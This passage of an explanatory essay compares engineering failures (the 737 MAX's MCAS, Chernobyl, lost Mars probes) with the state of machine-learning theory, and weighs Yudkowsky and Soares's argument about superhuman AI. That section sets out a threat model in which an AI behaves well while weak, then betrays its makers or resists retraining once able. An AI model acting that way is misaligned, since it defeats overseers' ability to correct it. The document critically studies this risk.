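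The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and these tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added a program called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS took the angle from a single sensor, although the aircraft had one on each side of the nose.

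Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee published its final report on the Jakarta crash on 25 October 2019. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) describes the report's nine contributing factors, including the reliance of the flight-control software, MCAS, on one sensor. A workshop had miscalibrated that sensor during an overhaul, so it read 21 degrees too high. According to slides from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF (2020), MCAS could command up to 2.5 degrees of nose-down movement at a time and repeat the command five seconds after the pilots had countered it. The crew manuals did not mention MCAS.

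Boeing's safety assessment classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "Major", which allows a failure rate 10,000 times higher than "Catastrophic" does. The classification assumed that pilots would notice and correct the problem quickly. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming pilots would respond within three seconds, and that the Indonesian investigators found this assumption wrong once MCAS had activated repeatedly. In September 2019 the NTSB reported that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time.

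If engineers had classified the failure as catastrophic, the rule against single faults would have prohibited relying on a single sensor. They did not, and GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash* reports that the committee found the design met all certification requirements.

The papers given to the FAA also understated how far MCAS could move the stabiliser. MSDN Magazine, a Microsoft publication for programmers, says the papers listed 0.6 degrees per activation. MCAS could actually move it 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser could travel a little under five degrees nose-down from neutral, so two uncorrected activations would take it to the limit, rather than the eight implied by the lower figure.

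Daniels argued in a 2020 mailing-list message, *Correctness by Construction*, that there was no evidence that MCAS failed to meet its requirements. Its designers seemed to have considered only one activation, so the requirements allowed it to activate repeatedly until the stabiliser was fully nose-down. A different part of the MAX's software did fail its requirements. Every MAX should have had a warning for when the two sensors disagreed, but Boeing admitted in May 2019 that the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional display. Better checking of the code might have caught that fault, but it would not have prevented MCAS from activating repeatedly.

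Boeing changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors, to activate only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never to push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. None of these changes required a new theory of software. *Boeing 737 MAX Safe to Fly?* (Hampton and Daniels, 2021) describes the aircraft's return to service after 20 months.

Fleischman and Crawford compare the MAX with the Therac-25 and find similarities in the hazard analysis, the testing and the manufacturers' responses to the first accidents. The Therac-25's software contained coding errors that AECL could have found by checking it against its specification, but MCAS met its specification, so the same check would not have revealed a problem.

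### Leveson's hazard analysis

Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, had been developing a method for analyzing such failures long before the MAX flew. In traditional hazard analysis, analysts consider which parts might break and what would follow. With Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they consider how a system could become dangerous even if every part does what its makers specified. Analysts using STPA treat safety as a control problem, in which a controller such as a pilot or a program gives commands and receives feedback about their effect.

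The *STPA Handbook*, which Leveson wrote with John Thomas in 2018, divides the work into four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive.
3. Find the commands that would be unsafe, and when.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.

In step 3, the analysts examine every command in four ways. For the command by which MCAS lowers the nose, the results might look like this:

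| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it when needed | The aircraft nears a stall and MCAS does nothing |
| The controller gives it when it causes a hazard | MCAS lowers the nose in normal flight |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | MCAS acts again before the pilots have recovered from its last command |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | MCAS moves the stabiliser until the pilots can't raise the nose |

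In Step 4, the analysts ask, for instance, why MCAS would lower the nose in normal flight. One answer is that its only sensor reads too high, so they add a requirement to compare two sensors. The analysts treat the pilots as controllers too. Pilots who have never heard of MCAS may misread what the aircraft is doing and give the wrong command, so the analysts also add requirements for manuals and training.

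This table is easy to produce after two crashes. Leveson has cited a fairer trial, in which the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research organisation, had teams analyse the same nuclear plant system using different methods. An accident had already happened on a system of that design, but the analysts did not know about it, and only the STPA team found how it could occur. This is encouraging, although it is only one accident and the report comes from Leveson, who invented STPA.

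STPA might not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes. Boeing considered an unwanted MCAS activation and decided that pilots would handle it. A team using STPA with the same three-second assumption about pilot response could have identified the right scenario and still dismissed it. STPA also doesn't produce a failure rate, so a regulator who wants evidence of a one-in-a-billion rate has to get it elsewhere. Its advantage is that it includes assumptions about pilots and sensors among the things to check, whereas engineers working to the software objectives of DO-178C largely take them as given.

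### Licensing and legal liability

The steamboat act of 1852 required boats to pass inspections and engineers to hold licences. Some people have long wanted programmers to be licensed too. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. Parnas supported licensing, but the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, opposed it. In 2000, Leveson helped write a report for the association, which concluded that the existing system of engineering licences would do little for safety-critical software. One reason was that the exams tested subjects, such as thermodynamics, that most programmers never use.

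In 2013 American licensing boards introduced an exam for software engineers. They dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it in five sittings, and no comparable American exam has replaced it. In Canada, where the law restricts the title "engineer", Alberta changed its rules in 2023 to let people call themselves software engineers without a licence. The movement to license software engineers has therefore weakened since the 1990s.

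Licensing would not automatically have affected Boeing, because most American states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers. Much of the aircraft industry therefore designs its products without licensed engineers. A licence might have given an engineer at Boeing a professional duty to object, but only if lawmakers had removed the exemption. Fleischman and Crawford instead suggest ways to make codes of ethics more effective. These codes have the same problem as licences, since someone who follows one may have to defy an employer.

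A European Union directive adopted in 2024 treats software, including AI systems, as a product under liability law. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Someone injured by a defective program will have to prove that the program was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. A court may presume these things if the technology makes them excessively difficult to prove. Makers also remain responsible for defects they introduce through updates. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business.

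The United States has no equivalent federal law, and sellers of ordinary software commonly disclaim liability in their licence terms. Some courts are becoming more willing to treat software as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI. Software inside an aircraft has always been easier to sue over, because the aircraft is plainly a product.

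The MAX cases show that penalties tend to fall on the company rather than on individuals. Boeing paid large settlements, and in November 2025 a federal judge dismissed the criminal case against it after it reached an agreement with the Justice Department worth more than $1.1 billion. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a test pilot they accused of misleading the FAA about MCAS, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. They charged no engineers over the MCAS requirements.

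One reason lawmakers have not done more may be that software seldom kills many people at once. Jones (2018), in the discussion message *A Fire Code for Software?*, recalled an estimate that software kills or permanently injures perhaps 200 people each year. He added that such deaths go unnoticed unless they all happen together. Congress passed its first boiler law after many people died at once on the steamboat *Moselle*.

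That law is also a reason for caution about relying on liability, because its negligence rule had no detectable effect on explosions. Unlike many steamboat owners, large software companies can usually pay damages. But a victim must also know that a program caused the injury, and a wrong dose or a late alarm leaves less evidence than a burst boiler.

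## Is machine learning alchemy or an early steam engine?

Developers of an airliner's critical software have to show which requirement each part of the program serves. Nobody can do this for a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training, and researchers often can't explain why their training methods work either. Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, criticised this lack of understanding in December 2017 while accepting an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. "Machine learning has become alchemy," he said. The next day Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, replied that this was like criticising James Watt for not knowing thermodynamics.

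### Rahimi's charge

According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), a news report on the dispute, Rahimi credited alchemists with discovering metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines. (Metallurgy and glass are much older than alchemy.) But alchemists also believed they could turn base metals into gold, and better furnaces would not have helped, because their theory was wrong. Rahimi was worried because machine learning was moving into healthcare and public debate. He wanted to live in a society whose systems rested on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

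Several of Rahimi's examples concerned gradient descent, the standard way to train a network. The program measures the network's error, called the loss, on some data, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that should reduce the loss, and repeats. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Rahimi showed a network of only two layers on which gradient descent failed to settle at a minimum of the loss. He also described networks that trained very differently after programmers changed how the computer rounded numbers or the order in which it added them.

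Colleagues questioned two of these examples, and Rahimi and Recht responded a few days later in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017). The rounding failure was an ordinary bug. At each step, Adam, a popular version of gradient descent, divides by 1 minus a power of a setting that is normally 0.999. The new rounding turned 0.999 into 1, so Adam was dividing by zero. A colleague thought the two-layer example was not a fair test because its condition number, a measure of how lopsided the problem is, was too high at 10²⁰. Rahimi and Recht reduced it to 10⁵ and saw similar behaviour.

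Rahimi's best-known example was batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015. A network trains on small batches of examples. For each value inside the network, batch normalisation subtracts the batch's average and divides by the batch's standard deviation. Suppose a batch has four pictures, and one value inside the network is 2, 4, 6 and 8 for them. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so the normalised values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If earlier layers change during training and the values double to 4, 8, 12 and 16, the normalised values stay the same.

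Ioffe and Szegedy thought this was why the method sped up training. Without it, they argued, each layer has to keep adjusting to changes in the layers before it, a problem they called internal covariate shift. Practitioners adopted the explanation along with the method. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complained that researchers were repeating a speculation as fact, and admitted that Steinhardt had presented speculation as explanation in his own papers. *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?* (2018), a blog post about the controversy, quotes François Chollet of Google saying that people in the field relied on "folklore and magic spells".

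In their addendum, Rahimi and Recht said that by rigour they mostly meant better experiments, not more mathematics. They did not want the field to invent things more slowly, and they called "because it worked" a justification of last resort. Rahimi had also meant to say that batch normalisation worked amazingly well, but he panicked on stage and left the sentence out. The addendum also raises a problem that is harder to fix. Practitioners adjust a network's design until gradient descent can train it, so a mathematically better training method may do worse on the same network.

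### LeCun's reply

In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that devices had almost always come before the theory that explained them, and gave the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer as examples. He wrote that theorists prefer simple phenomena and study a complicated one only when it has become important in practice. He compared researchers who insist on well-understood methods to someone who looks for lost keys under a street light because it is easier to see there.

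LeCun also thought that the demand for theory had already done harm. He argued that the field had abandoned neural networks "for over 10 years", despite evidence that they worked, because nobody could guarantee that gradient descent would find a good solution. Synced dates the neglect to the 1980s, but networks were popular late in that decade and fell out of favour mainly from the mid-1990s.

LeCun's own results support only part of this claim. In 1998 he and his colleagues compared methods of reading handwritten digits. Their best network misread 0.7 percent of the digits, and the best support vector machine, a rival method with a tidier theory, misread 0.8 percent, so a researcher who chose the latter for its theory lost little accuracy on this task. Networks pulled far ahead at recognising photographs only in 2012, when researchers could train them on more than a million labelled pictures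 with fast graphics processors. The demand for theory may have delayed the field by some years, but a shortage of data and computing power also held it back.

Within hours, Rahimi conceded a good deal in *Response to Yann LeCun*. He wrote that the problem was pedagogy, not theory, and that alchemical approaches were important because they solved immediate problems. He said experts had built their intuition by running many experiments, while newcomers saw only whole models that seemed to work by magic. He asked for simple experiments and theorems that would let experts pass on what they knew.

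LeCun agreed that these would be useful but doubted that there were simple theorems specific to neural networks. He pointed out that nobody has an exact general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity or for the flow of a fluid. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because engineers can still use known equations to calculate the flow over a wing before they build it. Researchers also know the equations that govern a network's training, but working through them step by step is the same as training the network, and they have no way to predict the result with less computation.

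*Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a post on a computer science blog, accepted LeCun's point about practical work but defended the theorists. It argued that people who want to understand the field, and not just find methods that work, have good reason to start with the problems that are easiest to analyze.

### What the inventors already knew

LeCun is right that each device came before some important theory. But inventors could also draw on earlier science:

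| Device | Science available at the time | Later theory |
|---|---|---|
| Telescope, 1608 | Studies of refraction since antiquity; Kepler's account of how the eye forms an image, 1604 | Kepler's account of the telescope, 1611; the exact law of refraction in print, 1637 |
| Watt's steam engine, patented 1769 | Experiments on air pressure from the 1640s; Joseph Black's work on heat, about 1760 | Carnot's theory of heat engines, 1824; thermodynamics, about 1850 |
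| Powered aeroplane, 1903 | George Cayley's analysis of lift and drag, 1809; Otto Lilienthal's measurements of lift, 1889 | Mathematical theory of lift, mostly 1902–1918 |
| Radio, 1890s | Maxwell's theory of electromagnetic waves, 1865; Hertz's experiments, from 1887 | Information theory, 1948 |
| Electronic computer, 1940s | Turing's theory of computation, 1936 | Most of computer science |

Harvard Magazine's *Neural-Network Pioneer Yann LeCun on AI and Physics* (2019) reports LeCun's claim that Galileo used the telescope long before scientists understood optics. Galileo began observing the sky in 1609, and only two years later Kepler explained how the telescope worked and described a better one. Theory could also mislead. Newton concluded that telescopes with lenses would always produce coloured fringes, but eighteenth-century opticians greatly reduced the fringes by combining two kinds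 of glass.

Watt worked at the University of Glasgow, where the chemist Joseph Black had found that boiling water absorbs a great deal of heat without getting any hotter. Watt discovered for himself that steam could heat about six times its own weight of cold water to boiling, and Black explained why. Watt's result matches modern figures. Turning a gram of boiling water into steam takes about 540 calories, six times the 90 needed to heat a gram of water from 10°C to 100°C.

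Older steam engines cooled their cylinder at every stroke, then reheated it with fresh steam. Watt measured how much steam this wasted and avoided the waste by condensing the steam in a separate vessel. He later denied that he owed the idea to Black's theory, but he had learned what to improve by measuring heat.

The Wright brothers also depended on measurement. Their gliders of 1900 and 1901 produced much less lift than they had calculated from the formula of the time:

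lift = k × wing area × speed² × lift coefficient

The lift coefficient depends on the shape and angle of the wing. For pounds, square feet and miles per hour, engineers usually set k at 0.005. The Wrights worked out from their glider flights that k should be about 0.0033. They also measured the lift coefficients of dozens of model wings in their wind tunnel. The aeroplane they flew in 1903 had 510 square feet of wing and weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot. At 30 miles per hour and a lift coefficient of 0.5, the old value of k gives about 1,150 pounds of lift, and the Wrights' value gives about 760. They could therefore predict that a wing would carry the load before they flew the aeroplane, although they couldn't explain why air behaved that way.

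Radio is the clearest exception to LeCun's rule, because Maxwell's theory predicted radio waves more than twenty years before Hertz produced them. LeCun can count radio as an example only because he chose information theory, which is about messages, as the matching theory. In *Yann LeCun, seminar talk at the Institute for Advanced Study, 2019/2/22*, he was more cautious about aeroplanes, writing that aerodynamics "largely" followed them. He also called empiricism legitimate but inefficient, and said the challenge was to find an equivalent of thermodynamics for learning.

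### Inventing a device and deploying it

LeCun's history shows that people can invent something useful before its theory is complete, but not that wide use is safe at that stage, and LeCun didn't claim it was. Rahimi's remarks about healthcare and public debate, however, were about use. The harm a poorly understood device can do depends largely on how it fails and who is nearby. A poor telescope gives a blurred picture, and the first aeroplanes mostly endangered people who had chosen to fly them, but exploding boilers killed thousands of ordinary steamboat passengers.

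The steam engine also shows that the theory that improves a device may not be the one that makes it safe. According to thermodynamics, a heat engine can turn at most this fraction of its heat into work:

1 − (temperature of the condenser / temperature of the boiler)

The temperatures are in kelvins, which are degrees Celsius plus 273. With the condenser at 40°C, the limit is 16 percent for a boiler at 100°C and 31 percent for one at 180°C. An engineer who followed this theory would therefore want hotter steam at higher pressure, which put more stress on the boiler. Thermodynamics did not cover rust in a riveted seam. A thermodynamics of learning, the kind LeCun wants, could similarly help people build more powerful AI systems without helping them predict when those systems would cause harm.

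### How researchers tested batch normalisation

Within months of Rahimi's talk, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues at MIT ran the kind of simple experiment he had asked for. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), they trained three versions of a network to recognise small pictures. The first had no batch normalisation, the second had it, and the third had it with random noise added straight afterwards. The noise changed at every step, so each layer's inputs kept shifting. If batch normalisation worked by keeping those inputs stable, the noise should have removed most of the benefit.

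The noisy network trained nearly as well as the normalised one and much better than the plain one, even though its layers received less stable inputs than the plain network's did. The researchers also tried a broader definition of internal covariate shift. For each layer, they compared the adjustment that gradient descent would make before updating the earlier layers with the one it would make afterwards. By this measure, the normalised networks often had at least as much shift as the plain ones.

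Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change. To see why this would help, suppose the loss is (c/2)w², where w is a weight and c measures how sharply the loss curves. With a learning rate of η, each step of gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηc. The weight approaches its best value, 0, only if η is less than 2/c. A learning rate of 0.25 multiplies w by −1.5 at each step if c is 10, so the error grows, but by 0.75 if c is 1, so the error shrinks.

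The researchers measured how much the gradient, which the program uses to adjust the weights, changed along a step. Early in training, it changed nearly a hundred times less in the normalised network than in the plain one. They also found that other kinds of normalisation trained networks about as well, even though they made the layers' inputs shift more than in a plain network.

This is strong evidence against the original explanation but doesn't settle which explanation is right. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) accepted the evidence but raised the possibility that part of the benefit comes from separating the length of a set of weights from its direction. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2024), a partial reproduction of an earlier paper with that title, describes the main benefit as allowing higher learning rates, which is compatible with a smoother loss.

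A better test of an explanation is whether engineers can use it to do without the method it explains. According to slides from the *nfnets talk*, batch normalisation uses extra memory and often causes bugs, because the examples in a batch affect one another. The speakers therefore proposed identifying its benefits and reproducing them by other means. In 2021 the resulting networks, NFNets, matched the best normalised networks at recognising photographs.

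The episode supports both LeCun and Rahimi. Engineers could use a good method for years without understanding it, as LeCun argued and as the cathedral masons had done. But researchers had also accepted a poor explanation of the method, as Rahimi argued, and the experiment that exposed it did not need a new theory. By the time of that experiment, more than 6,000 papers had cited the method, according to Santurkar and colleagues.

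### The charge against advanced AI

Researchers continued to discuss Rahimi's comparison. LeCun and other panelists considered how accurate it was in the Institute for Advanced Study's *The Epistemology of Deep Learning*, and Kolter (2024) offered "a lukewarm defense of alchemy" in *Is this really science?*. Others have made the same criticism of AI systems that may become more capable than humans, whose failures could be much worse than a network that won't train.

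In 2023 Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that AI used to be a science. Its early researchers tried to develop a working theory of how minds think, but failed. Most of their successors train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data without trying to understand the minds that might result. Soares thought that without such a science, people had little chance of getting a system smarter than themselves to pursue the goals they intended.

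Soares expected two problems even if researchers tried to catch up. First, as people learned enough about a system to control it, they would also learn how to make it more powerful, and probably sooner than they learned to control it. Second, regulators would struggle to tell a real solution from one that only seemed plausible while the field had no agreed theory. Batch normalisation gives the second worry some support, since it is a much simpler matter and thousands of specialists still accepted a poor explanation of it.

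However, the old science of AI is a weak standard for judging machine learning. Its researchers wanted a theory of minds, but they never had one that could predict how a capable artificial mind would behave. The field has lost that ambition more than it has lost a body of knowledge, and it now has working systems to test ideas on.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which has a chapter called "An Alchemy, Not a Science". They write that companies grow AI systems instead of crafting them. Engineers understand the training process but not the billions of numbers it produces. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the leading plans for controlling a superhuman system as hopeful ideas from a field too immature for researchers to tell which would work.

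Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people know too little to build safe superhuman AI now, not that it is impossible in principle. Alchemists, by contrast, were attempting something their methods could not achieve. A closer comparison might be a high-pressure boiler built before anyone had measured the strength of iron plate. Their conclusion also depends on the claim that people will get only one attempt, because with more attempts builders could learn from their failures even without a theory.

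### What theory could predict by 2026

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful. They repeat LeCun's examples of the steam engine and the aeroplane, and argue that a "mechanics" of learning is emerging. But they also say that theory plays little role in everyday practice, and that training and applying large models is still "more alchemy than science".

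One success is a method for setting the learning rate, called maximal update parameterisation. Engineers can't afford to train a huge network many times to find the best rate, so they find it for a narrow network and scale it to the wider one. For the inner layers of a network trained with Adam, the rate is inversely proportional to the width. If a network 256 units wide trains best at a rate of 0.004, one 4,096 units wide should use 0.004/16, or 0.00025. Like a mason's rule of proportion, this works at different scales, but it also has a theory behind it. The theory describes networks of infinite width and doesn't fully explain why the rule works so well at ordinary sizes.

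Researchers can also predict how sharply the loss will curve during one kind of training. In the earlier example, a weight can settle only if the curvature c is less than 2/η. When researchers train a typical network on all its examples at once, the sharpest curvature rises to about 2/η and then stays near there. They can partly explain why it stops there, but not why it rises in realistic networks.

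The most useful predictions come from scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and the computing power used to train it. If the loss is proportional to computing power raised to −0.05, ten times as much computing power reduces it by about 11 percent. Engineers have to find the exponent by training smaller models first, since no theory reliably predicts it in realistic cases.

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text on average, but engineers can infer little from it about what the model can do. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) compares AI development to industrial chemistry, in which engineers control the ingredients and conditions to get the product they want. AI engineers can aim for a particular loss in this way, but they don't know in advance exactly which abilities or other properties the model will have. Two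 networks can also do equally well on the training data but behave differently on new data, because they compute their answers in different ways.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give a mathematical reason why training might favour the wrong solution. In a branch of statistics called singular learning theory, each solution has a score of approximately

n × loss + λ × ln n

where n is the number of examples and λ measures how complex the solution is. The solution with the lower score is the more probable one. Suppose the developers want a complex solution with a loss of 0.50, but a simpler one that misses part of what they want has a loss of 0.52:

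| Examples | Simple solution (λ = 10) | Intended solution (λ = 40) | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 589 | 776 | Simple |
| 100,000 | 52,115 | 50,461 | Intended |

With too few examples, the simple solution is more probable even though the data fit the intended one better. This result is about Bayesian inference, which updates probabilities as data arrive, and gradient descent may not behave the same way. The result shows how training could go wrong, but a company can't yet use it to determine whether a particular model has gone wrong.

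According to Simon and colleagues, the emerging theory is also meant more to predict typical behaviour accurately than to give guarantees about the worst case. Such predictions are enough for choosing a learning rate, but someone judging whether a system is safe needs to know about rare failures and inputs chosen by attackers.

Interpretability researchers try to fill this gap by working out how trained networks work inside. In 2023 Neel Nanda and his colleagues explained how a small network did clock arithmetic, in which numbers start again from 0 after reaching a limit. The network had learned to treat each number as an angle and add the angles using trigonometry. Soares says people would show real understanding if they could write a program by hand that does part of what a trained network does. This work comes close for one narrow task, though the researchers worked out the method only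 after the network had learned it.

Simon and colleagues call interpretability "largely a qualitative science" that depends more on human judgement than on simple laws. Even very small networks can be hard to explain completely. The Alignment Research Center has published a collection of such networks, *AlgZoo*, as test cases. The largest has 1,408 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while large AI models commonly have hundreds of billions.

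## Reactors, space probes and the loss of trial and error

People can learn to build something safely without a theory if they survive their failures. The masons at Beauvais repaired their fallen choir, and boilermakers improved their boilers after decades of explosions. Yudkowsky and Soares, who call AI an alchemy, argue that people could not learn this way with superintelligent AI, which they define as machine intelligence that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. If such a system wanted to kill everyone and could, nobody would be left to learn from the failure.

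### The argument from a single attempt

*Resources for Chapter 10*, a page on the book's website, describes alignment as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without causing a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the work into a time before the AI can kill everyone and a time after. Their argument has four steps:

1. Engineers can safely test their methods only on systems too weak to take over.
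2. A system that could take over is in a different situation, because betraying its makers might now succeed.
3. A method that works in one situation may fail in the other, and engineers without a theory can't tell in advance whether it will.
4. If it fails, they can't correct it and try again.

The book's online supplement, which a reader quotes beneath the essay *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, explains the second step with a co-worker called Bob. If you were thinking of making Bob dictator of your country, you might first let him play dictator of your town. He might behave well there only because the townspeople could still beat him up.

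On the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), Soares compared AI companies to engineers who admit their aeroplane has no landing gear. The engineers plan to build the gear during the flight, put their chance of success at 80 percent and invite everyone aboard. Few people would accept those odds, but the comparison assumes the landing gear is missing, which the critics dispute.

The other comparisons each illustrate a different difficulty:

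| Comparison | What Yudkowsky and Soares think AI shares with it | What people could do after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Space probe | Tests only approximate the real conditions, and nobody can reach the probe after launch | Build another probe |
| Nuclear reactor | A fast process feeds on itself, and the margin for error is narrow | Redesign the other reactors |
| *Titan* submersible | Instruments gave warnings that nobody knew how to read | Examine the wreck |

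### How Chernobyl lost its margin

In a nuclear reactor, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases energy and two or three more neutrons. Let k be the average number of those that go on to split another nucleus. The power stays steady if k is 1, and each generation of neutrons is 0.1 percent larger than the last if k is 1.001.

Fission releases most of its neutrons at once. *Nuclear Reactions* (Denker, 2021) gives a time scale of about 100 microseconds for these prompt neutrons in a moderated reactor, the usual kind, in which a material such as water or graphite slows the neutrons down. That allows about 10,000 generations a second, so if each generation had 1.001 times as many neutrons as the last (k = 1.001), the power would multiply about 22,000 times in one second. No operator or machine could move the control rods, which absorb neutrons, fast enough to stop the increase.

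Reactors are controllable because about 0.65 percent of the neutrons from uranium arrive late, after about 13 seconds on average. They come from unstable fragments of the split nuclei. As long as k is below about 1.0065, the reaction can't grow without these delayed neutrons and has to wait for them. If x is k − 1, the time the power takes to double is roughly

0.69 × 13 seconds × (0.0065 − x) / x

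| k | Time for the power to double |
|---|---|
| 1.001 | 50 seconds |
| 1.003 | 10 seconds |
| 1.005 | 3 seconds |
| 1.0075 | 0.07 seconds |

The last row is past the limit, so the formula no longer applies and the prompt neutrons alone determine how fast the reaction grows. The formula is approximate because it treats all the delayed neutrons as equally late. But it shows that a change in k of well under 1 percent is enough to cut the time operators have to react from most of a minute to none.

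The margin at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was even narrower, at about 0.5 percent, because plutonium, which releases fewer delayed neutrons, had built up in the fuel. The reactor's design, the RBMK, also made the margin easy to cross. Graphite slowed the neutrons, while water carried away the heat and absorbed some neutrons. When the water boiled, it absorbed fewer, so k rose, the reactor grew hotter and more water boiled. Losing all the water could have raised k by more than four times the margin. In most Western reactors the water also slows the neutrons, so losing it lowers k.

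On the night of 25 April 1986, the staff at Chernobyl wanted to test whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. The regional electricity controller had delayed the test by about nine hours, leaving the reactor at half power. During that time xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, built up in the fuel. Shortly after midnight the power fell to about 1 percent of its maximum. According to The Fortnightly Review, the Soviet government trained plant staff on a need-to-know basis, and nobody working on the reactor understood why the power had fallen.

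The operators pulled out almost all the control rods to bring the power back up, but reached only 200 megawatts of heat, although the test plan called for at least 700. The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but only about eight remained. The staff had also blocked a signal that would have shut the reactor down when the turbine stopped. When they began the test at 1:23 a.m., the pumps slowed and more of the water turned to steam.

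Thirty-six seconds later, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. The rods needed about 18 seconds to insert fully, and each had a length of graphite hanging below its neutron-absorbing section. As the rods moved down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which raised k there before the absorbing sections arrived. Within seconds the power passed ten times its normal maximum, and the reactor exploded.

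The accident had the features Yudkowsky and Soares point to, but a missing theory did not cause it. Physicists understood delayed neutrons, and the designers knew that boiling raised k. In 1983, tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had shown that inserting the rods could briefly increase the power. The designers informed other plants and proposed changes, but had not made them at Chernobyl by 1986. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why Is the US So Anxious to Unlearn the Lessons of the Chernobyl Disaster?* reports a common claim in Western countries that their regulators would never have licensed the design. If so, stricter licensing could have prevented the accident using physics already known.

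Trial and error also continued after the Chernobyl accident, which caused thyroid cancer in thousands of children. Engineers changed the fuel and the rods in the remaining RBMKs and added permanent absorbers, which made the effect of losing all the water smaller than the margin. Russia still runs several of these reactors.

Steven Adler, in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that nuclear scientists know exactly which multiplication rate makes a reaction run away, while nobody knows the equivalent threshold for AI. The closest AI equivalent of a chain reaction would be systems that do research on better systems. The multiplication rate, k, would then be how much further improvement each improvement makes possible, and long experiments and other slow steps might slow the process as delayed neutrons slow a reactor. Nobody has shown that this k exceeds 1 or that a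 sharp threshold exists, so the reactor comparison illustrates the danger but doesn't show how likely it is.

### Probes beyond repair

A space probe is a clearer example of a system that gets only one attempt. The Space Review's *The dark side of space disaster theories* mentions three Mars missions that NASA lost to technical errors in the 1990s. One of them was the Mars Polar Lander, which lost contact on 3 December 1999 as it came in to land.

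The most likely cause was a premature signal. The lander unfolded its legs about 1,500 metres above the ground, and the jolt probably made a sensor in one leg respond as if it had touched down. The software stored this signal. At 40 metres it began checking for touchdown, found the stored signal and switched off the engines. The lander was then falling at 13 metres per second. With Martian gravity at 3.7 metres per second squared, it would have hit the ground at

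√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second

Mars Polar Lander was built to land at about 2.4 metres per second. Engineers could have prevented its loss with a small change to the program. They had tested the legs, but with the sensors wired wrongly, and they didn't repeat the test after correcting the wiring. A radio signal took about 14 minutes to reach Earth, so nobody could have intervened during the landing. The lander also sent no data during its descent, so investigators could only infer the cause.

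*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) begins with a probe that engineers could repair remotely. Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to fail. In November 1982, NASA's engineers sent it new software to improve battery charging and accidentally overwrote the data it used to point its antenna at Earth. They never regained contact. A column in the magazine F&SF describes a similar loss, in which a Russian technician sent a command with a wrong digit to a probe bound for Phobos, a moon of Mars, and the probe spun out of control.

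Viking's engineers could correct their mistakes until they made one that prevented further corrections. AI developers can likewise retrain today's systems, but they might not be able to retrain one that was capable of resisting. Viking's antenna turned away by accident, but an AI would resist retraining only if it had a goal that retraining threatened. We can't learn from space probes whether an AI would have such a goal.

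In *A non-review*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never mention the reactors and spacecraft that worked. Their examples do make success look rarer than it is. Nine of the ten landers NASA has sent to Mars landed safely, including Viking 1, its first attempt. In 2008 NASA landed a spacecraft closely related to the lost Polar Lander, which supports Adler's point that a space agency can try again if it has a few years and hundreds of millions of dollars.

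Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, but say they need a solid understanding of what they are doing. Even that may not be enough. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, opens an essay on superintelligence with Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers had a good theory of the bomb, but they expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15 because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing. They survived the test, so they were able to correct the mistake in later designs.

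### Warnings aboard the Titan

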